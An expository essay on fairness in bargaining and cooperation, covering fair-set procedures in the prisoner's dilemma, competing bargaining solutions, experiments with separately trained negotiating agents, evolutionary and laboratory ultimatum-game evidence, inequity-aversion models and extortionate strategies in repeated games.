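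The examples use a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player chooses a probability of cooperating. If both players consider themselves exploited whenever the other gets more, the fair sets overlap where the players cooperate with equal probability, and the procedure selects full cooperation, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

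Now suppose each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. If u is the payoff each gets at the best point of overlap, then

u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u)

so u is about 0.77. The two keep more than three quarters of the gains from full cooperation, although each thinks it should get more than the other.

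In a third example, one player objects only to getting less than the other, while the second always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as it does. Every outcome in which the second player always cooperates is then in both fair sets and Pareto optimal. The second player could get anything from 1 down to −1, even though mutual defection would give it 0, because the procedure protects players only from what they themselves consider exploitation.

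### The cost of disagreeing honestly

The agents may disagree because they use different fairness standards. Let d₁ and d₂ be their outside options and u₁ and u₂ their payoffs. In these terms, the Nash bargaining solution maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

If m₁ and m₂ are the most each agent could get without leaving the other worse off than its outside option, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which

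(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

Suppose A and B can reach any payoffs in the region with corners (0, 0), (100, 0), (50, 50) and (0, 50), with A's payoff first, and that both get 0 if they disagree. On the edge from (50, 50) to (100, 0), their payoffs add up to 100. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their payoffs, so each gets 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution sets payoffs in proportion to the most each could get, which is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets about 66.7 and B about 33.3.

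If every outcome that gives A more than 50 became impossible, the Nash solution would stay at (50, 50), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move there because A's best possible payoff would be lower. B can reasonably argue that outcomes nobody would choose shouldn't affect the terms. A can reasonably reply that its better prospects should entitle it to more.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called the Nash solution the only reasonable one because it doesn't depend on the units in which each agent measures its payoff, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't either. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) suggests that the Nash solution may be a good Schelling point, an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. That would be a reason to use it when agents can't talk, but it doesn't show that A's standard is unfair.

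If A believes in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B in the Nash solution, the cost depends on how they handle the disagreement.

| How they handle it | A expects | B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist on their own standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each gets what the other thinks it deserves | 50 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| A proposes its terms and B accepts about 3/4 of the time | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| B proposes its terms and A accepts about 2/3 of the time | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

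If either agent gave in, the total would be 100. Agents who protect themselves against exploitation therefore lose between a sixth and a third of the gains in this example, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. Baumann uses the same two solutions to show how ideas of fairness can differ.

### Programs trained on different standards

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when companies separately train programs to negotiate for them. In one of their games, two agents choose between two options. If both choose the first, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. The first option has the higher total, while the second is better for the worse-off agent. If both follow the same coin flip, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, which gives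 the highest product of payoffs.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents with two kinds of learning algorithm that normally produce cooperation. One accounts for how the other agent will learn, and the other is a form of tit-for-tat that aims at a chosen measure of welfare and punishes deviations. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. The pairs usually cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, where it is clear what cooperation means. In the repeated two-option game and a coin game that favoured one player, they did slightly worse if both agents aimed at the same measure of welfare and much worse if they aimed at different ones. In the coin game that favoured one player, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook the pursuit of a different impartial measure for defection and punished it.

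The researchers then gave the tit-for-tat agents several acceptable standards. When such an agent detects that its partner is following another standard in its set, it picks a new standard at random, and it punishes only behaviour it still counts as defection. Pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. But an agent that accepts two standards will end up following whichever one an inflexible partner insists on. So each company has a reason to make its agent flexible, but would do even better if only the other company did. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, which negotiators often try to hide.

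If stubbornness wins against flexible partners, agents may race to commit first. A might commit to demanding 66.7 at the same moment that B commits to demanding 50. Their demands add up to 116.7, but they have only 100 to divide, so they get nothing. Baumann lists such incompatible commitments among the reasons even intelligent agents may end up in destructive conflicts. He suggests that agents punish in proportion to the offence and settle for partial cooperation where they can, rather than refuse to cooperate ever again after a single offence.

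Probabilistic refusal also makes such a race less attractive. If A demands 66.7, B can accept with a probability slightly below three quarters, whether A is bluffing or has irrevocably bound itself. A then expects slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing by committing early rather than accepting B's terms.

Refusing an unfair offer is riskier when a failed deal is a disaster. Suppose both agents lose 50 if they don't agree, a fair deal gives each of them 3, and A demands terms that give it 6 and B nothing. B can make the demand worse for A than the fair deal by accepting it slightly less than 95% of the time. If A makes the demand anyway, B loses about 2.7 on average instead of breaking even, and there is about a 5% chance of disaster. The policy may be worth it if it deters nearly all such demands, but not if A can't understand it or doesn't believe it.

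### When a reputation for refusing spreads

Agents could also refuse unfair offers without working out that refusing benefits them. Evolutionary models show which strategies survive when higher-earning ones spread through inheritance or imitation. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes the simplest case, in which responders who can't commit themselves evolve to accept every positive offer.

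*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) shows how reputation can make it pay to refuse a low offer. It starts with a game without reputation, in which players can make only a high offer or a low one. Greedy players make low offers and accept them, fair players make high offers and reject low ones, and tolerant players make high offers but accept low ones. When everyone makes high offers, tolerant players do as well as fair ones, so their numbers can grow by chance. Greedy players then exploit them, spread and take over.

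Now suppose proposers sometimes find out that a responder accepts low offers, and offer such responders a little less on average. Tolerant players then do worse than fair ones, so they no longer help greedy players spread. Either fairness or greed can take over, depending on how common each was at the start. If the high offer is 40% of the total and known accepters are offered 10 percentage points less on average, greed takes over a mixture of greedy and fair players only if more than 70% start out greedy.

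They also simulated populations of 100 players who could make any offer and set any minimum they would accept. Players reproduced in proportion to their earnings, and their offspring inherited their strategies with small random changes. A fraction of the population learned of each accepted offer. Proposers made their usual offer or the lowest they knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller, and occasionally tried a slightly lower one. When nobody learned of past deals, offers and minimum demands fell close to zero. As more players learned of them, both rose towards half. The same two players didn't have to meet again for this to happen, because a responder who rejected a low offer gave up money at once but got better offers from others later.

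However, the equal split is partly due to Nowak and colleagues' assumption that players never demand more as responders than they keep for themselves as proposers. They acknowledge that without this restriction, proposers who know the responder's minimum have to give away almost everything, because the responder is in effect making the offer. Reputation thus favours whoever can credibly refuse, and the split is fair only if something else limits what that person can demand. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and punishment*, likewise find that in a small version of the game, punishment alone doesn't sustain fairness but reputation can.

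### Can chance variation do the same?

*Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, 2013) uses a model without reputation. Each of 100 players plays everyone else as both proposer and responder. Players who earn more are more likely to reproduce, but some offspring get a strategy chosen at random. If payoffs have only a weak effect on who reproduces, the average amount players offer and the minimum they accept both rise well above zero. Both stay low when payoffs have a strong effect and random strategies are rare.

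One possible reason is that a responder loses less from a rejected offer than the proposer does. Suppose a responder rejects 1 out of 10 but would have accepted 2. The responder loses 1, while the proposer loses the 8 it could have kept by offering 2. Demanding responders therefore disappear only slowly, and proposers do well to offer a little extra in case they meet one. Rand and colleagues also found in an experiment that people who were less certain how successful others were tended to offer and demand more.

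Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the result comes mainly from how the model generates new strategies. A random offer or demand averages half the total, so new random strategies raise the average in a population with low offers. When they changed each inherited offer or demand by at most 10 percentage points, averages stayed low unless payoffs had even less effect on reproduction. If payoffs have no effect, offers and demands average half because half is the midpoint of the range. A researcher can therefore make the model match almost any average between zero and half by weakening the effect of payoffs enough, so a match is weak evidence for the model.

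They also point out that in this model a responder never benefits from refusing. The most common minimum demand should therefore be zero, and higher demands should be increasingly rare. This pattern does not appear in laboratory experiments, which counts against any explanation based only on how little a responder loses by refusing.

In another paper called *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Schank and Miller (2026) ask why selection would be weak on something as important to survival as dividing resources. In their model, agents live in small groups, must gather resources to reproduce, and must wait a minimum time between births. The wait limits what a proposer gains by making a low offer, since extra food doesn't bring the next birth forward. Rejected offers waste resources, so groups with many rejections have fewer children. Generous offers evolved reliably when the model had both groups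 and waiting times. In large populations where anyone could meet anyone, offers stayed much lower. Lasting food shortages also lowered offers, sometimes to about the level in simulations without waiting times.

Proposers in this model make generous offers because everyone loses when an offer is rejected. Responders evolve to accept much less than proposers typically offer. The model can therefore explain generous proposers, but not responders who profit from refusing.

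### Finding someone else to deal with

In models of partner choice, agents who refuse an offer can look for another partner. The evolutionary theorists Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard showed how this could produce equal division even when the proposer has all the power within each encounter. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide, a coin flip decides who proposes, and an agent who leaves will find a new partner and flip again. Whatever the usual split, an agent can expect an average of 5 from the next encounter. If changing partners reduces an agent's payoff by c, a responder should refuse anything below 5 − c. When c is 0.5, proposers have to offer 4.5, but when c is 4 they can offer 1.

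Changing partners doesn't help an agent who is always the responder. If everyone offers 3, a responder who leaves loses c and gets another offer of 3, so the responder will accept slightly less than 3. Once all proposers offer slightly less, responders will accept less again, and offers fall towards zero. Low offers therefore survive if c is large or if the same agents always have the weaker role. Debove, André and Baumard combined an experiment, simulations and a mathematical model in *Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015), and concluded that partner choice leads to fairness only when people have equal outside options.

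Partner choice is therefore weaker support for the refusal claim than it first appears. A responder that turns down 3 because it expects 4.5 elsewhere is rejecting an offer worth less than its outside option, as the minimal claim predicts. An observer who counted only the current offer would wrongly conclude that the responder gave up a gain to reject unfairness.

DeScioli (2013) objects that if fairness depends on people's alternatives, they should accept the prices that supply and demand produce, yet they often consider those prices unfair. One possible reply is that people learned or inherited a fixed standard of fairness in settings where partners were easy to replace and roles often changed, and still apply it elsewhere. Someone with a fixed standard would refuse a low offer even when nobody is watching and no other partner is available, whereas an agent that worked out the benefits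 each time would accept it.

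## One-off offers and the ultimatum game

An agent that refuses low offers only to protect its reputation should accept them when nobody will find out. Researchers test whether people do this by having anonymous strangers play the ultimatum game once. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, so a responder who turns down a positive offer has refused a deal worth more than their outside option of zero.

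### What people offer and what they reject

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze reported the first such experiment in *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining* (1982). Proposers had between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered exactly half and the average offer was 37%, whereas the standard prediction is an offer close to zero. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. One player gave up 1.20 marks out of 4, as Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) note in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*.

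Hundreds of experiments have followed. Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Tisserand's later meta-analysis of 42 articles, *Ultimatum game*, put the average offer at 42.3%. Schank and Miller's 2026 paper summarises several of these meta-analyses. The most common offer is half, and fewer than 4% of offers are a tenth of the money or less.

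A rejection rate of 16% understates how strongly responders object to low offers, because proposers seldom make the offers people dislike most. In Western, industrialised countries, responders reject offers below 20% about half the time and almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%, according to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (2025). In the data that Schank and Miller summarise, the rejection rate falls in roughly a straight line, from very high for the lowest offers to very low for an even split. If responders cared only about money, they would never reject an offer worth having. A small 2025 experiment, *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, found the same pattern, with participants rejecting 42% of extremely unfair offers, 13% of moderately unfair ones and 1% of fair ones.

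Rejection rates also depend on how experimenters ask the question. Some use the strategy method, in which responders state in advance the lowest offer they would accept. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that this raises the rejection rate by about 13 percentage points, so people seem tougher when they set a minimum in advance than when they respond to an actual offer. The average minimum in such studies is about 27% of the total.

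Responders also care much more about their share of the total than about the amount they receive. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that making the total 48% larger lowers the rejection rate by as much as raising the offer by one percentage point. If the offer is $4 out of $10, the larger total gives the responder $1.92 more at the same share, while the extra percentage point gives only 10 cents more.

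### Places where people accept less

Most of these players were students, many of them in economics. Joseph Henrich played the game with 21 Machiguenga men in the Peruvian Amazon, with $160 at stake, and the average offer was only 26%. He and his colleagues later found large differences among 15 small-scale societies. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares Kenyan farmers with American students. The farmers were much less willing to accept low offers, and almost half of them rejected an offer of 30%. By contrast, Henrich and Henrich report in *Fairness Without Punishment* that most players in two villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji would accept an offer of zero.

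If B came from one of those villages, it would probably accept the transfer of 1.8. The claim that agents refuse such deals therefore doesn't apply to everyone, and a planner who knows how low an offer the local responders will accept can set the terms accordingly.

It is harder to explain why responders reject offers more often in some places than in others. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences in offers between world regions, but responders in Asia rejected more often than those in the United States, and responders in the western United States rejected less often than those in the east. None of the national scores they tested for individualism, trust, attitudes to competition, income and inequality predicted behaviour. Where people had more respect for authority, proposers offered less, but responders were no more willing to accept. Studies that compare countries also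 tend to use one city in each. One such study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse.

### Rejecting a month's income

If people would give up a few dollars to punish a stranger, but not a sum that matters to them, we could learn little from the ultimatum game about jobs or partnerships. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, ran the game in Indonesia, where lower incomes made it possible to raise the total to three times what an average participant spent in a month. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage, but proposers offered about the same share, and behaviour did not uniformly move toward the self-interested prediction.

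Proposers' generosity limits such experiments, because an experimenter can't see whether people would reject 10% of a fortune if nobody offers it. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, therefore designed their game to encourage low offers. They ran it in villages in Northeast India with totals from 20 rupees to 20,000, roughly a year's income. According to a summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), responders rejected more than a quarter of proposals when about a month's income was at stake, but 1 of 24 when a year's income was at stake. Proposers also offered smaller shares but larger amounts as the stakes rose.

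The fall to 1 rejection in 24 offers is striking but imprecise, because with so few offers the true rejection rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about a fifth. The finding at a month's income is just as informative, since it shows that hardship doesn't stop everyone from refusing.

Rotella, Larney and Barclay, in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers*, pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants to test whether people are less generous when more is at stake. They found that stake size had at most a small effect on offers in the ultimatum game. This doesn't conflict with the results from India, because a proposer with a year's income to lose has good reason to stay generous even if responders have become more willing to accept low offers.

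### A formula for disliking unequal shares

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a simple model of inequity aversion. If player i gets x_i and the other player gets x_j, player i's satisfaction with the outcome is

U_i = x_i − α × max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β × max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The number α measures how much i minds being behind, and β how much i minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most α, so nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. They also assume that β is less than 1, so nobody would throw money away just to stop being ahead.

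Suppose a proposer offers a share s of the total, where s is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to the responder. Rejecting is worth 0, since both get nothing and neither is behind. The responder therefore rejects any share below

α/(1 + 2α)

At α = 0.5, the threshold is 25%. It stays below half however large α is, so in this model nobody rejects an equal split.

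The same reasoning applies to the running example. If B refuses, both agents get 1 and there is no gap. If B joins, it gets 3 − t and A gets 3 + t, which puts B behind by 2t. B joins only if 3 − t − 2αt is at least 1, so t can be at most 2/(1 + 2α).

| B's aversion to being behind (α) | Smallest share of the surplus B accepts | Largest transfer B accepts | B's payoff at that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
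| 0 | 0% | 2 | 1 |
| 0.056 | 5% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.426 | 23% | 1.08 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1 | 2 |
| 1.18 | 35% | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.22 | 2.78 |

A very slight dislike of being behind is enough to make B refuse at t = 1.8. B would gain only 0.2 by joining but would end up 3.6 behind A, so it refuses once α exceeds 0.2/3.6, or about 0.056. Typical estimates of α are much higher. *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* combines 85 estimates from 26 articles and finds a mean of 0.426. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* reports that Blanco, Engelmann and Normann got an average of 1.18 from ultimatum and dictator games. (In a dictator game, the other player can't reject the split.) But α varies a lot between people, and for some it is close to zero.

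Suppose A wants as much as possible for itself and knows how α varies among potential partners, but doesn't know its partner B's α. In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt used to illustrate their model, 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. If A asks for a transfer of just under 2, only the first group accepts, and A expects about 2.2. If A asks for 1, the second group also accepts, and A expects 2.8. If A asks for two thirds, 90% accept, and A expects 3.4. For the remaining 10% to accept, A would have to lower the transfer to 0.22, which would give it 3.22.

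A does best by asking for two thirds of the surplus, which leaves B a third, and one B in ten refuses. In laboratory experiments, too, proposers offer more than most responders would insist on, and responders still refuse some offers. A chooses this offer because it has worked out how much unfairness most people will put up with, not because it is being fair. If A also disliked being ahead, with a β above 0.5, it would prefer an equal split even if B were certain to accept less.

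### The same low offer, made for different reasons

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, only the final payoffs matter, so a responder who rejects 2 points out of 10 should reject them whatever else the proposer could have offered. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) tested this by giving proposers only two ways to divide 10 points. One always gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2, and the experimenters varied the other.

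| What the proposer could have given instead | Responders who rejected 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 44% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 2 (no real choice) | 18% |
| 0 | 9% |

The model predicts the same rejection rate for every row. It can explain why 18% rejected the offer when the proposer had no choice, since they could object only to the outcome. But it can't explain why rejections rose to 44% when the proposer had passed up an equal split, or fell to 9% when the only alternative was to give nothing. Responders seem to have judged what the choice revealed about the proposer as well as the points they received.

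At t = 1.8, A and B's situation is like the first row, because nothing prevented an equal split. If A had paid heavily to set up the scheme and could not have offered B more without losing money, players in B's position would probably refuse the same payoff of 1.2 less often.

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) tested how much the proposer's intention matters by asking participants the least they would accept out of $10. They demanded $2.91 on average when the person who would keep the rest had proposed the split, but $1.20 when a random device had chosen it and another participant would still get the rest. The possible payoffs were identical, yet fitting the Fehr-Schmidt formula to these averages requires an α of about 0.70 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. Some people evidently dislike being behind even when nobody is to blame, though much less than when the other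 person chose the split.

Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to offers to split $10. Each saw ten offers that they believed came from people and ten from a computer, and half of each set were equal splits. Participants rejected offers of $1 and $2 more often when they came from people, and unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with disgust and other negative emotions. This comparison is less clean than Blount's because a computer has no use for money, so rejecting its offer may not have felt like reducing inequality with anyone.

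A planner might draw the uncomfortable conclusion from these experiments that people may be more willing to accept an unequal transfer if it seems to come from a formula than if they can see who chose it, even when whoever wrote the formula gets the money.

### Refusing when only the refuser pays

In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps their share. If the offer is 2 out of 10, rejecting it leaves the responder 2 poorer and widens the gap between them and the proposer from 6 to 8. Nobody who fits the Fehr-Schmidt model would reject, however large their α.

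Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The Private Rejection of Unfair Offers and Emotional Commitment*, studied the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing but the proposer still keeps their share. They found that 30% to 40% of responders rejected unfair offers, compared with 60% to 70% in the ordinary ultimatum game. Responders rejected unfair offers about as often in another version, where the proposer never learned that the responder could reject the offer, so a rejection couldn't send a message.

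The lower rate in the impunity game suggests that about half of ordinary rejections depend on being able to hurt the proposer. The rest persist even when refusing doesn't make the outcome more equal or punish anyone. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that these come from an emotional commitment to refusing unfair treatment, even when refusing is useless. Such a commitment could have developed because it usually protects people who deal with the same partners again, which would fit the evolutionary accounts of reputation. Some players may also have wanted to keep their self-respect and thought it worth the small sum they gave up.

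*Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte, 2026) reviews 31 studies and describes several other influences that a model based only on payoffs would leave out. In one study, responders who had worked to earn the money rejected unequal offers more often than those who had been given it. In another, the researchers interpreted rejection as a way to avoid accepting an inferior status. People reject more unfair offers when they are in a bad mood and accept more of them when they feel grateful. In one study, the average offer responders expected determined what they would accept, and they were less strict when they expected offers to vary widely.

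*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (2025) concludes that people can learn an aversion to being ahead as well as to being behind. Participants responded to offers of 10% to 90% of the total, before and after a phase in which they learned about someone else's preferences. Rejecting an offer of 90% because of an aversion to being ahead is hard to reconcile with Fehr and Schmidt's model, since the responder would need a β above 1.125 and they assume that β is always below 1.

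The model could fit the evidence if α and β varied with who made the offer, what else they could have offered and how the responder felt that day. But α would then no longer be a fixed trait of B, so a planner couldn't estimate it in one setting and use it to predict refusals in another. The table of thresholds is most useful as a rough guide for cases where B knows that A chose the terms and could have chosen better ones.

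### Would the same people leave?

The ultimatum game is good evidence for the refusal claim. Many people in many countries turn down money because the split is unfair, even when they gain nothing by refusing. The game gives much less support to the precondition claim, because responders nearly always accept offers that let the proposer keep 60% of the money, and in places like the Yasawan villages proposers could keep almost everything.

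Whether refusals like these would break up a lasting arrangement depends partly on what happens to A when B leaves. In the laboratory, a rejection leaves the proposer with nothing, which is much of its appeal to the responder. If A can replace B on the same terms, A still gets 4.8, and B goes from 3.6 behind to 3.8 behind. B would therefore stay, whatever its α, if it would keep comparing itself with A after leaving, but would still refuse if leaving ended the comparison. The model doesn't specify whom people compare themselves with after they leave, and one-off experiments can't settle this because the relationship ends either way.

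The high-stakes results from the Indian villages may not carry over to decisions about quitting a job over fairness. A responder who rejects a year's income gets nothing, while a worker who quits a job that pays slightly better than the next one loses only the difference. Similarly, B's loss at t = 1.8 is 0.2, however large its total payoff. For people with good alternatives, the small-stakes experiments may be the better guide.

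An agent in a lasting arrangement also has many chances to leave. The 13% rejection rate for moderately unfair offers in the 2025 experiment is an average, so it doesn't show how many arrangements would last, which a planner would want to know. If each person refuses at random 13% of the time, and a single refusal ends the arrangement, only about 6% of arrangements would survive 20 such decisions. If 13% of people always refuse and the rest never do, everyone who objects would leave at the first decision and the other 87% of arrangements would survive indefinitely.

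Time could also change what people find acceptable. If they judge offers by what they have come to expect, B might get used to 1.2 and stop resenting it. Or the resentment might build up, as Rawls's strains of commitment would suggest. The first experiment hints at this, since players who came back after a week rejected more offers, but the offers had also become worse. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no effect of experience on rejection rates once they took the size of the offer into account. A few rounds with different strangers are also weak evidence of how people would respond over years with the same partner.

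Responders in the ultimatum game can only accept or reject; they can't accept the money and then do less for it. The game may therefore understate how often unfair terms cause trouble. Chowdhury and colleagues report that people are more willing to reject when they lose little by it, and an agent often loses less by withholding effort than by leaving. A B that would never give up its 0.2 might still work a little less hard if the planner were unlikely to notice.

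## Repeated games against an exploitative partner

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the ultimatum game, players can cooperate partially, by cooperating in some rounds and defecting in others. Suppose A and B play the original game from the running example many times, without the fine or the transfer. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that either player can force a lopsided division on the other. A can do this without a planner, by making its probability of cooperating depend in the right way on what happened in the previous round. Such an extortionate strategy makes full cooperation B's most profitable reply, while A takes a fixed larger share of the surplus.

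### How A can take three quarters of the surplus

In the version researchers later tested on people, A defects in the first round and then follows the table below. The gains are relative to the payoff of 1 that each player gets when both defect.

| Previous round (A, B) | A's chance of cooperating now | Change from A's previous move | A's gain | B's gain | A's gain minus 3 times B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
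| Cooperate, cooperate | 9/13 | −4/13 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −13/13 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/13 | +7/13 | 4 | −1 | +7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, A's previous move counts as 1 if A cooperated and 0 if A defected. Over a long game, the changes in that column must average zero, because A's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. Every number in the last column is 13 times the one in the third, so the last column must average zero too. A's average gain is therefore three times B's, whatever B does.

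If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. B gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, averaging about 1.91 a round. A gets 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, averaging about 3.73. Compared with mutual defection, B gains 0.91 a round and A gains 2.73. If B cooperates less, both gains shrink in the same proportion, so B earns most by always cooperating. B then gets a quarter of the surplus, the same share as with a transfer of 1 in the running example.

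A can choose other ratios. Press and Dyson call the ratio the extortion factor, χ. If B always cooperates, B gets (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ) and A gets (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ). A strategy with a factor of 1 gives equal payoffs. One example is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. As the factor grows, A's payoff approaches 4.33 and B's falls towards 1, at which point B has no reason to cooperate. B can't escape by remembering more than one round, because any strategy with a longer memory does only as well against A as some strategy that remembers one round.

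B can still refuse, in the hope that A will settle for less. Press and Dyson point out that the repeated game then becomes an ultimatum game. But if A has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", refusing just leaves B with a lower payoff. B might also refuse because it dislikes being behind. Each unit that B gains puts it 2 units further behind A, so in the Fehr-Schmidt model B should cooperate fully if its α (the weight it puts on being behind) is below 0.5 and never cooperate if it is above. The average estimate of α is 0.426, just below that threshold.

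Two extortioners do badly against each other, because neither will cooperate first and both get 1. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"* (2012), the online discussion that accompanied the paper, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak note that a successful strategy spreads, so it meets its own kind more and more often. Extortioners that could recognise each other would avoid the problem, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to counteract the recognition. Dyson drew attention to a computer tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin in which an extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score, while a generous one won few matches and scored highly.

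### People who would not fully cooperate

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested these strategies on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, with possible payoffs of 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. The researchers didn't tell the students whether their partner was a person or a machine. Two of the programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5.

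The other two programs used generous strategies, which start by cooperating and always cooperate after both players have done so. A student who always cooperated with either one would earn 30 cents a round, and so would the program. If the student defects, the program falls short of 30 cents by more than the student does. The strongly generous program's shortfall is three times the student's.

| Students' behaviour | Against extortionate programs | Against generous programs |
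|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all 60 rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Cooperation in the first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Cooperation in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students who cooperated fully in the last ten rounds | Under 14% | Over 63% |
| Students who refused to cooperate in the last ten rounds | A third | 1 in 30 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students who played them, as the theory requires, but the generous programs earned over 18% more overall than the extortionate ones. The strongly and mildly extortionate programs made 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round, while the generous ones made 23.7 and 23.5.

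Withholding cooperation worked as a costly punishment. When students facing the strongly extortionate program cooperated 10 percentage points less often, they lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. Students in this group earned an average of €7.65 on top of their show-up fee. They could have earned about €11 by always cooperating, so they gave up roughly a third of that.

The size of the reward for cooperating can't explain the difference. Always cooperating earns a student about 9 cents a round more than always defecting with the strongly extortionate program, and about 8 cents more with the strongly generous one. If the students had cared only about money and understood the programs, they would have cooperated fully with both. More than half of them said in a questionnaire that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

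However, ordinary reciprocity could produce much of the gap even if nobody minded the unequal split. The extortionate programs defect in the first round and never cooperate after mutual defection, so a student who copied the partner's last move would get stuck defecting. The generous programs sometimes cooperate after mutual defection. In the experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. In a long game, a person who followed only these two averages would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones, which is most of the difference that Hilbe and colleagues found.

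This calculation isn't an independent test, because the two averages come from the same students. Hilbe and colleagues also point out that people may reciprocate partly to enforce fair outcomes. But people can reciprocate without noticing that they are getting a quarter of the surplus, which would be hard to see because the division emerges only over many rounds. The Fehr-Schmidt model also predicts full cooperation or none, but more than half of the students facing an extortionate program were somewhere in between in the last ten rounds.

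### Five hundred rounds against a known program

The students may also have needed more time to discover that cooperating earned them more. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested this with 256 students at Zhejiang University, using the strongly extortionate and strongly generous strategies from the earlier experiment. Students played either 60 or 500 rounds. The researchers told half the students that they faced a fixed computer program, and the other half only that they faced a fixed opponent.

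| Rounds | Told it was a computer? | Which program earned more? | Cooperation with the extortionate program over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous | No significant trend |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No significant trend |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate | Rose |

In the long games with disclosure, the extortionate program earned an average of 2.94 a round and the generous one 2.26, each against different students. The fixed relation between payoffs implies that the students earned about 1.65 against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one. They cooperated with the two at similar rates, 68% and 65% respectively. Half of the students facing extortion let the program earn more than the 3 a round it would have got from constant mutual cooperation.

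People seem to have needed time to discover that cooperation paid, and many seem to have kept experimenting with it only if they knew they faced a machine. A lack of time can't be the whole explanation for the earlier result, because students who played 500 rounds without knowing what they faced had just as much chance to learn, yet their cooperation with the extortionate program fell. Knowing about the computer wasn't enough either, since students who had that knowledge but played only 60 rounds still cooperated more with the generous program.

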